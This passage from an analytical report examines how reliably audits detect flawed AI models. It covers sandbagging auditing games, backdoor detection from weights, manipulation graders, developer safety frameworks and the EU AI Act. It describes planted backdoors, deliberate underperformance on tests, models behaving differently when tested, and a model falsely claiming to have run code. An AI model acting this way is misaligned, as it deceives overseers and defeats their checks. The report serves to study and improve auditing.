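Half of the answers in the study were manipulative, a far higher share than in most real use. The table below uses GPT-4.1's average error rates to estimate precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually manipulative, when manipulative answers are less common.

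| Manipulative answers | Precision, told what to look for | Precision, not told |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 49% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that current audits cannot reliably detect covert influence in deployed models, and that the EU's ban on manipulative AI is therefore hard to enforce. That follows if a regulator has to act on single answers, but an escalating audit can pool many answers from one model, which helps a great deal when the behaviour is common. Without being told what to look for, GPT-4.1 would flag about 19% of a clean model's answers. If a flawed model manipulated the user in a fifth of its answers, GPT-4.1 would flag about 31% of all its answers, and roughly 100 answers would be enough to catch the model 90% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate.

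If the model manipulated in only 1% of its answers, the grader would mark 19.6% of all its answers, and the same test would need about 36,000 answers. As with rare failures, uneven grading would make the result unreliable. If a clean model's style led the grader to mark 20% of its answers, that model would look worse than the flawed one.

The study found no consistent benefit from newer graders. GPT-5.4 missed more manipulative answers than GPT-4.1 when neither was told what to look for (27% against 20%), and its overall score was slightly lower. But its false-alarm rate was about half as high (10% against 19%). If 1% of answers were manipulative, its precision would be about 7%, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 was therefore the better grader for rare behaviour, although its precision was still poor.

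### When routine tests do not react

The manipulation in that study was obvious in the answers the graders read, but a narrow flaw may never appear in the answers. Kane and colleagues made five flawed models that misbehaved only in a particular context, and paired each with a clean control. They collected 100 answers from every model for each of ten kinds of prompt designed to reveal hidden behaviour. The flawed models' answers showed signs of hidden behaviour no more often than the controls' answers did.

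Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner looks for backdoors by first letting a model generate text freely, in the hope that it will repeat some of the examples used to plant the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

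*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leading models already behave differently when they recognise a test. Sensitivity measured on planted flaws may therefore overstate how many flaws a trigger would catch in these models.

Kane and colleagues could tell the two models in each of the five pairs apart when they were allowed to train them. They fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small share of the weights. A model that already had the behaviour picked it up more readily than its control. The method also distinguished the seven confirmed AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B.

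The method is not ready to be used as a trigger. Auditors have to guess the behaviour before they can look for it, and Kane and colleagues did not establish error rates. The best share of weights also varies, from 3–10% for most behaviours to 10–50% for one, so an auditor who tries several shares needs to correct for multiple tests. The method seems better suited to following up a specific suspicion.

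### What investigators find with deeper access

AuditBench was designed to compare investigators' tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. The agent could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

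| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of an automated search for misbehaviour | 30.9% |
| Automatically generated prompts, best of three versions | 58.0% |
| White-box: steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box tools that generated large numbers of varied prompts. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. Steering a model towards honesty hurt performance the most, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

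White-box tools can still be useful in individual cases. One group of models was biased against AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. On an easier version, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With a tool that breaks the model's activations down into recognisable concepts, it succeeded in eight runs, because the tool brought up concepts related to regulation. But two of the prompt generators did better, with 15 successes each. The agent, Haiku, is a small model that often failed to follow up good evidence, so a more capable agent might make better use of the white-box tools.

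These success rates provide little evidence about whether an investigation can tell a real alarm from a false one. Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the agent never had to decide whether there was anything to find. If the auditors gave it a clean model, it would still have to produce ten guesses.

The sandbagging game run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic did include clean models. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on certain tests and three clean ones. It could give the clean models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people then had to say which models were sandbagging. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second they had another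 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the investigators were right about one of the five models. They accused all three clean models and judged only Cedar, which had a planted flaw, fit for release. Training the models helped them catch Cedar and clear Maple, but they also withdrew their correct accusation of Oak, so they ended with two right out of five.

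In both phases, the team was more likely to accuse a clean model than a flawed one. An audit programme that relied on this team to confirm its alarms would have done better without it. But the numbers are far too small to give a reliable rate. Accusing three out of three clean models is compatible with a true false-accusation rate as low as 37%. The rules also rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably overstate what the team believed.

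One mistake involved Yew, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct padded to look like a larger model. The investigators had an openly labelled copy of the same model as their trusted reference, but they expected Yew to be more capable and found its ordinary failures suspicious. Investigators responding to an alarm run the same risk, because they start out expecting to find something.

Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also raised some clean models' scores. One of them, Baobab, gained ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so the investigators remained suspicious of it. They ran out of time before they could try this training on the test where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by 35 points. They recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging,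 whether or not anyone has detected it.

The clean models in this game were also unusually hard to clear, because a team of experts had designed them to look suspicious. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the investigators flagged none of the three clean models. They identified one of the two sandbagging models and moderately suspected the other. Most clean models in a real programme would probably fall between those in the two games in difficulty.

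### Screening weights for backdoors

A backdoor is present in a model's weights whether or not a prompt triggers it, and two studies from November 2026 looked for backdoors there. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to write code that sends web requests to the wrong address when a prompt contains a secret phrase. A script compared each copy with the base model and made a one-page list of the words that the weight changes affected most. GPT-6 Astra then read the list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

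Bulut also tried a low-compute alternative that runs the models. The base model and the fine-tuned model each processed six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. None of the tasks contained the secret phrase. The table gives the results of both methods and the results that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports for Microsoft's scanner.

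| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight page, fully fine-tuned models | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Weight page, adapters | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Output comparison, fully fine-tuned models | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Output comparison, adapters | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |

Adapters are small sets of added weights that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. The weight page missed every backdoor in the adapters, partly because one of its two tables covers a part of the network that these adapters do not change.

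If the weight page had the same error rates in the invented programme, it would flag eight or nine of the ten flawed models and about 22 of the 990 clean ones, so 28% of its alarms would be correct. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.07%, which would mean about 40 false alarms and only 17% of alarms being correct. Both estimates assume that the ten flawed models all have the kind of backdoor that Bulut designed the page to show. The page also revealed most backdoors that redirected requests in other ways, but it missed all 12 that changed a single character of the address. When another language model proposed new kinds of harmful change, GPT-6 Astra flagged only two of 16.

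Both methods need few enough resources to be routine tests. Reading one page typically took 12 seconds. The output comparison needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to words, which is grey-box access, and it reacted to a backdoor that ordinary prompts would almost never have revealed. A programme could therefore find more flaws by moving some of the less resource-intensive checks that use deeper access into the first tier and keeping the more intensive ones for escalation. This works only for models that have a trusted base model for comparison, and developers would have to agree to the deeper access for every model they submit.

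A weight check used as a second stage can be very informative or nearly worthless, depending on the kind of flaw. In the earlier example, the routine trigger's alarms are correct 15% of the time. If the weight page's errors are independent of the trigger's, the probability of a flaw rises to about 88% when the page also flags the model and falls to about 3% when it does not. But for a kind of flaw that the page reveals only two times in 16, a clean page lowers the probability only from 15% to 14%, which gives auditors almost no reason to close the case.

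*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly the changes in a model's weights act on each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, compared with what is normal for clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked word or fragment was part of the real trigger phrase. Investigators can then put likely completions of the phrase into a prompt and see whether the model misbehaves.

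They do need to take that last step, because a trace in the weights does not prove that the model is dangerous. In one case the method still identified the trigger after later training had destroyed the backdoor. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, so a model with no trace may still be dangerous.

Deep access therefore seems able to show whether an alarm is justified when auditors can use it to make a specific prediction and test the prediction by running the model. The investigators looking for sandbagging mostly found only suspicious signs, and clean models showed similar ones.

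### A threshold that fitted one way of training

Khilar also used the method for the simpler task of deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models held back for this purpose, all trained at the same learning rate (the size of the adjustments training makes at each step). Khilar then tested six clean models, some of them trained at a quarter of that rate. Two of these exceeded the threshold, by 5% and 6%.

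The likely reason is how the score is computed. It subtracts the weight changes of a clean reference model from those of the suspect model, then tests whether the result looks like an ordinary difference between two clean models. A model trained at a low learning rate has changed very little, so the result is mostly the reference model's changes, which do not look like an ordinary difference. Khilar gives this explanation for parts of a network that training left unchanged, and it probably applies here too.

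The fix was to rescale each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting, so that a slowly trained model no longer stood out just because it had changed less. After rescaling, none of the six clean models crossed the threshold, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run.

Rescaling corrects for one known difference between training recipes, but it may not correct for differences in training data, model size or length of training. In Bulut's study, the threshold for the best simple scoring rule flagged no clean models in the development set, but it flagged 26 of 320 new clean models (8%) and 17 of 27 clean models (63%) built on a larger base model. Another of Bulut's rules caught none of the 47 backdoored small models, but with the same threshold it separated backdoored and clean large models perfectly.

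The sandbagging game had a similar problem with a detector that measures signs of deception in a model's activations. The clean model Maple scored high against a small baseline of ordinary conversations, which made the investigators more suspicious of it. The effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues used a larger and more varied baseline.

A threshold based on too few clean models can be unreliable even when the recipe doesn't change. One of Khilar's thresholds, for models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, is based on a single held-out clean model, and a second clean model would have an even chance of exceeding it.

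An audit programme would need clean models that resemble the ones it screens, and preferably a separate threshold for each base model and type of fine-tuning. Developers would also need to disclose how they trained their models, because auditors who see only answers cannot tell which threshold applies. Otherwise, a developer with an unusual but harmless training method could set off a false alarm every time.

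### How many clean controls it takes

Besides the clean models used to set the threshold, auditors need a separate group of clean models to estimate how often it raises false alarms. If none of the n models in this second group triggers an alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n by the rule of three. The last column applies that limit to the invented programme.

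| Clean controls, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms this allows among 990 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Khilar, after rescaling) | 39% | 389 |
| 13 (Microsoft's scanner) | 21% | 204 |
| 59 | 5% | 49 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Raising no false alarms on 13 clean models is therefore very little evidence of how a test would perform in a programme where 99% of models are clean. Even a test that raised none on 300 clean models could still raise ten a year in the programme, as many as there are flawed models. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the auditors would need about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

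Any false alarm among the controls raises the number of controls required. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 475 controls if one of them triggers an alarm and about 775 if three do. Even a test that meets the permitted rate can produce false alarms in the sample. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 controls will produce none.

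Bulut planned for this by deciding in advance that the method would succeed only if it flagged at most nine of the 320 clean models, which would put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate just below 5%. The method flagged seven. Most experiments with planted flaws have fewer clean models than flawed ones, but experiments meant to guide a screening programme need more clean models. If sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%, the programme finds one fewer of its ten flawed models, whereas a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 1% leads to about ten more needless investigations.

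Running 3,000 controls is practical for automated tests on small models. Bulut fine-tuned and checked 1,520 models in 38.5 hours on one workstation, so 3,000 would take about 76 hours. Fine-tuning models thousands of times larger would take far more computing, although auditors could also use existing public models as controls if they had good reason to believe them clean.

Human investigators spent 32 person-hours per model in the first phase of the sandbagging game. At that pace, 3,000 clean controls would take 96,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's full-time work. Even 59 controls, enough to show a false-accusation rate below 5%, would take about a year. A programme is therefore unlikely to establish a very low error rate for its deep investigations this way. However, it could occasionally include a clean control among the escalated models without telling the investigators. Twenty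 such controls over a few years would be enough to reveal a team that accuses most clean models, as the one in the game did.

The controls also have to differ from one another in the ways real models do. Testing on three thousand copies of one model, fine-tuned the same way with different random seeds, would show only that the test is reliable for models trained that way. It would have missed the false alarms that appeared when Khilar changed the learning rate or Bulut changed the base model.

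### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, so a behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave a fainter trace. In Bulut's study, the examples that planted the backdoor made up 4% to 22% of the fine-tuning data. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 models at the highest share and 11 of 16 at the lowest. Real attackers might use an even smaller share.

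The sandbagging models may have been harder to catch than natural ones in one respect. They were trained directly to underperform, so they could do it without reasoning about it, whereas a model that sandbags without such training might reveal this in its chain of thought. But Taylor and colleagues also warn that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove with training.

Natural flaws are also less clear-cut. Srivastav and colleagues looked for their ten hidden intentions in models already in use, with three models and five prompts for each intention. Every model showed the intention it was tested for at least once. There may be no clean models to use as controls for such mild behaviour. Auditors would have to set a limit on how often a model may show it, like the 1% limit in the 500-prompt test.

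Kane and colleagues provide some evidence that methods developed on planted flaws can also work on flaws that nobody planted on purpose. They studied Google's Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely reports having run code. Restricted fine-tuning brought out distress more readily in Gemma than in two other models. In Qwen, it brought out false reports more readily than two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. Other researchers had already discovered both flaws, so the method did not find anything new.

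Auditors estimating a trigger's sensitivity should give the most weight to flaws its designers did not have in mind. For Bulut's weight page, that means using the two detections in 16 rather than the 40 in 47. With only 16 models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. At the observed rate, the page would find about one of the invented programme's ten flawed models.

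## Triggers written into AI safety frameworks and law

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out when a model needs closer examination. The triggers are mostly based on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A model can have such a capability without being flawed, in which case it needs stronger safeguards rather than repair. But the process resembles an escalating audit, since a model that crosses a threshold on a simple test gets a more thorough investigation. The company usually runs both stages itself, so the second stage often involves harder tests and more experts but no new access for outsiders.

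The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that preceded it.

| Framework | What the company measures | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated tests of biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities | "Indicative thresholds" set in advance | Company leaders decide whether they need deeper tests |
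| Google DeepMind | Test results, expert assessments and other information | "Alert thresholds" set below each critical capability level | Experts judge how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and elapsed time | A fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements | A comprehensive assessment |
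| Anthropic, 2026 | The company's own judgement of capability and risk | "Significantly more capable" than models it has already analysed | A published analysis of the model's risks |

None of these documents gives a false-alarm rate or a sensitivity for its trigger.

### How the developers' triggers work

OpenAI runs its automated tests on every new model that might reach one of its danger levels. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for a "deep dive", which might be expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. A score above the indicative threshold does not automatically trigger a deep dive.

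OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is another word for positive predictive value. For the earlier trigger with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, precision would rise from 15% to 95% if the share of models with the capability rose from 1% to 50%. That share can rise this much within a generation or two of a developer's models, so precision measured on last year's models could be badly out of date.

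To avoid missing a capable model, OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best available tools, and treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI would use a test method that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high score. It also plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, but these would reveal capable models that the automated tests missed only if some deep dives covered models that had scored below the threshold.

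Google DeepMind's alert thresholds include a safety buffer, because they are meant to go off before a model becomes dangerous. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. In the simplest case, if a score of L corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by g points a month and the next assessment is T months away, the alert threshold should be

L − gT.

Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80%, scores rise by three points a month and the company tests every six months. The threshold should then be 62%. If scores start rising twice as fast, the company has to lower the threshold to 44% or test every three months. Google DeepMind publishes no such formula, but it says it may test more often or adjust its thresholds if progress outpaces the buffer.

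The company may also change a threshold after a model has crossed it, if experts find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the threshold was set so low that every new model would raise an alarm. But if the company moves a threshold whenever it is inconvenient, the threshold has no meaningful error rate. The company could avoid this problem by recording the alarm under the old threshold and applying the new one only to later models.

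Anthropic's 2025 policy had the most precise trigger of the three. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last assessed model, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted in months because it had no good way to measure what those improvements added. A model below both limits needed no further testing, although the official in charge of the policy could still order it.

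An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but this number was not always usable in practice. In a review of its first year under the policy, published on its update page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict buffers confidently. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

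Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and analyses a new model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those already covered. The policy does not define this phrase numerically, but its rule for external review still includes a numerical threshold. Anthropic must get an external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that readers need to assess the risk. A model can qualify as highly capable if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth. The reviewers would receive an almost complete version of the report, which is much less than deep access to the model.

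### What happened when models crossed a threshold

The best-documented case is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The first-stage cyber test had 12 hard challenges, each covering a single task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but experts read the transcripts, concluded that it could probably have solved both as intended, and counted them.

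The follow-up used 13 new challenges that simulated whole attacks, in which the model had to scout a network, break in, explore and then break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and released it, keeping its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

The scoring rule makes these counts harder to interpret. The testers gave models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a challenge has a 10% chance of solving it with 10 attempts and an 87% chance with 200. A threshold for the number of solved challenges therefore means little unless the testers also fix the number of attempts.

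Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already set off the cyber alert. Gemini 3.1 Pro also set it off, according to an excerpt from Google's model card reproduced by ConductAtlas. Google DeepMind judged that none of the four models had reached the critical level. The alerts are meant to come before a model reaches that level, so four alerts without a confirmed case are less of a concern than they would be in an ordinary screening programme. A model reaching the critical level without an earlier alert would be a more serious error, and these four alerts can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

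Changing an alert threshold can make it harder to compare models by their alerts, as happened with the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, though later analysis concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then stayed below the alert threshold, but under a revised framework that the company considers better calibrated to real-world harm. The missing alert therefore does not show that the newer model was less capable. It did notably better than Deep Think on a gene-cloning benchmark, and its score on a virology benchmark showed no significant change.

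OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which the company added safeguards without first establishing that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber capability. Models at that level can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

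OpenAI's null hypothesis here was in effect that the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind has a similar category for cases where it cannot rule out that a model is at a critical level. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise.

A rule of this kind requires the company to specify how much capability it wants to rule out. If Gemini 3 Pro could complete a quarter of all realistic attacks, and the 13 challenges were a random sample of them, it would fail all 13 only 2.4% of the time. If it could complete a tenth, it would fail all 13 25% of the time. Failing every challenge is therefore good evidence against a success rate of a quarter, but poor evidence against a tenth.

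### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its risks. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do and doesn't indicate whether the model has a hidden flaw.

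The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They define these points by measures such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or who can use the model, and justify their choices in their own frameworks. They then broaden the assessment or carry out a full one, depending on the results, monitoring after release and any serious incidents.

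A trigger point in the Code therefore determines when a company runs a routine test. The equivalent in the invented programme is the monthly schedule, not the threshold of 11 failures. The Code largely lets companies choose their tests and scores, and it prescribes no false-alarm rate or sensitivity. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

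Articles 90 to 92 of the Act come closer to an escalating audit:

- Under Article 90, a panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. It must set out the facts and its reasons.
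- Under Article 91, the Commission can request the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

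The AI Office can investigate systemic risks without an alert, and an alert does not oblige it to act. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these powers apply from August 2026. A Commission regulation from March 2025 sets the rules for the expert panel, and Article 92 requires further implementing rules on how evaluations will work.

"Reason to suspect" is a legal standard, and the Act does not define it as a probability. In the invented programme, the model with 12 failures had a p-value of 0.005 but only a 20% chance of being flawed. A panel could cite the p-value to justify an alert, and the developer could cite the 20% chance to contest it. An alert based on test results should give the likelihood ratio and the panel's assumed base rate, so that the AI Office can see where the two sides disagree.

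### Proposals for outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit can provide. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

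Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The recommended level therefore depends on how advanced a company is, not on how its models score on routine tests. Test results and monitoring matter more for how long an audit remains valid. The paper proposes that each finding list its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. A change to a model's configuration could then require a new review even if the model had not failed any test.

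Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a trigger with an explicit sample size. They worry that AI now writes so much of the leading companies' code that the people responsible no longer understand it. Auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and question the people who directed it, much as examiners question a doctoral student, and those people could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail.

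If 25% of all contributions would fail an audit, auditors need 17 randomly chosen audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, they would need 90. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest number for one quarter. When failures are rarer, they suggest looking for warning signs, such as code with little human review. Audits chosen that way find more problems but don't give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, so the plan keeps some audits random.

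These figures assume that failures are independent. If all 17 audits covered the work of three teams, and each team understood either all of its work or none of it, the 17 audits would provide little more information than three. If the failure rate is 25%, three audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure.

A single failure leads to closer scrutiny, and releases that depend on the work must wait until the staff close the gap in their understanding. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its authority to release anything. The published table gives only detection rates, but the same binomial calculation gives false-alarm rates. The table below assumes 17 independent audits and shows how often three kinds of unit would face closer scrutiny.

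| Failures needed for closer scrutiny | Unit that fails 25% of audits | Unit that fails 5% | Unit that fails 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 58% | 29% |
| 2 | 95% | 21% | 4% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% | 0.4% |

If a failure rate of 5% is acceptable, a trigger of one failure would put a sound unit under closer scrutiny in more than half of all quarters. Requiring two failures would make this much less frequent and still catch a unit with a 25% failure rate 95% of the time. One failure is the right trigger only if closer scrutiny imposes little burden or if no failure is acceptable. A single failure could still lead to a remedy for the piece of work that failed.

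Two of the design's rules protect the trigger from gaming. First, auditors can normally skip an audit if the paperwork looks convincing, but not if the contribution was randomly sampled. Second, if the interview does not take place within the time limit, the work faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the interview happens, so a team cannot avoid an alarm by being unavailable.

These auditors need access to code, plans and staff before they can choose what to examine, so no routine test could trigger that access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a similar arrangement. Independent evaluators would work inside a company with access like an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. The company and the evaluators agree the access in advance, and no test result triggers it. The chief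 executives of leading companies have committed to hosting such assessments.

GovAI recommends that the assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. They should cover how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators with this access could look for flaws that don't show up in a model's answers. But they would still have to decide which findings to pursue, and GovAI calls for clear escalation mechanisms. Embedding people in a company is also practical for only a few developers.

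### Precise numbers or expert judgement

Bodkin and colleagues want companies to commit in advance to a precise trigger, or "crisp gate". Companies already publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how often people have to intervene, but they note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of these figures would lead to limits. Without a threshold, it is unclear when the risk has become excessive. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes most of the latest update to that framework but objects that it still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

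The companies justify relying on judgement by saying that nobody yet knows which numbers to use. Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and prefers to require a strong argument that the model is safe. It concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Google DeepMind says the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI wants its advisers to consider a test's reliability as well as its score. Bodkin and colleagues quote one participant in a survey of 25 AI researchers, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger.

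Experience with fixed rules partly supports the companies. Anthropic once completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and says the delay improved them. It later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. A model could solve nearly all of the 12 cyber challenges and still be unable to complete a realistic attack, which illustrates the researcher's objection.

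Judgement has also become harder to rely on. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided not to depend on those assessments alone, and had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That test is easier to judge and leads to an investigation sooner.

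A fixed number seems the better way to decide whether to investigate further, provided the company can measure the quantity. A mistake at that stage mostly leads to some extra testing, and a rule set in advance is harder to relax when a release date is close. Judgement is harder to replace in deciding what a deeper investigation has found. The comprehension audits use both judgement and a fixed number, since experts grade each interview and the number of failures determines what happens to the unit.

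Expert judgments still need error rates, as the false accusations in the sandbagging game showed. For each threshold they have used, developers could publish which models crossed it, which did not, and what any further tests found. Google DeepMind's reports already include some of this for cyber capabilities, but outsiders could estimate misses only if the company also ran the harder tests on models that had stayed below the threshold.

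## The record of statistical alarms in nuclear inspection and vaccine safety

AI developers have only a few years of experience with escalation thresholds. Nuclear inspectors have used statistical alarms to open deeper investigations since the 1970s, and US vaccine safety researchers have run a similar system since 2005.

### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts plutonium or uranium to weapons. Reprocessing plants are among the hardest to inspect because they dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, so inspectors cannot count fuel rods. They have to measure solutions and powders instead, and every measurement has some error.

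Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, describe how the accounts work. The operator takes the amount of material in the plant at the start of a period, adds what comes in and subtracts what goes out. The result is the book inventory B, the amount that should be there at the end. The operator then measures what is actually there, the physical inventory I. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

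MUF = B − I.

At a plant with no diversion, this difference averages zero, but measurement errors give it a standard deviation σ. If someone diverts an amount M without changing the records, the average rises to M and σ stays the same. The inspectors set a threshold for MUF, and a result above it opens a "second action level", an investigation into whether the alarm was justified. As in an escalating audit, the alarm alone does not establish that anyone took material.

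For a chosen false-alarm rate, the threshold is Uσ, where U is the matching quantile of the normal distribution. The probability of detecting the diversion is

Φ(M/σ − U),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 5% false alarms, U is 1.645. To detect a diversion 95% of the time, M/σ − U must also be 1.645, so M has to be about 3.3σ. The same test would detect a diversion of one σ only 26% of the time.

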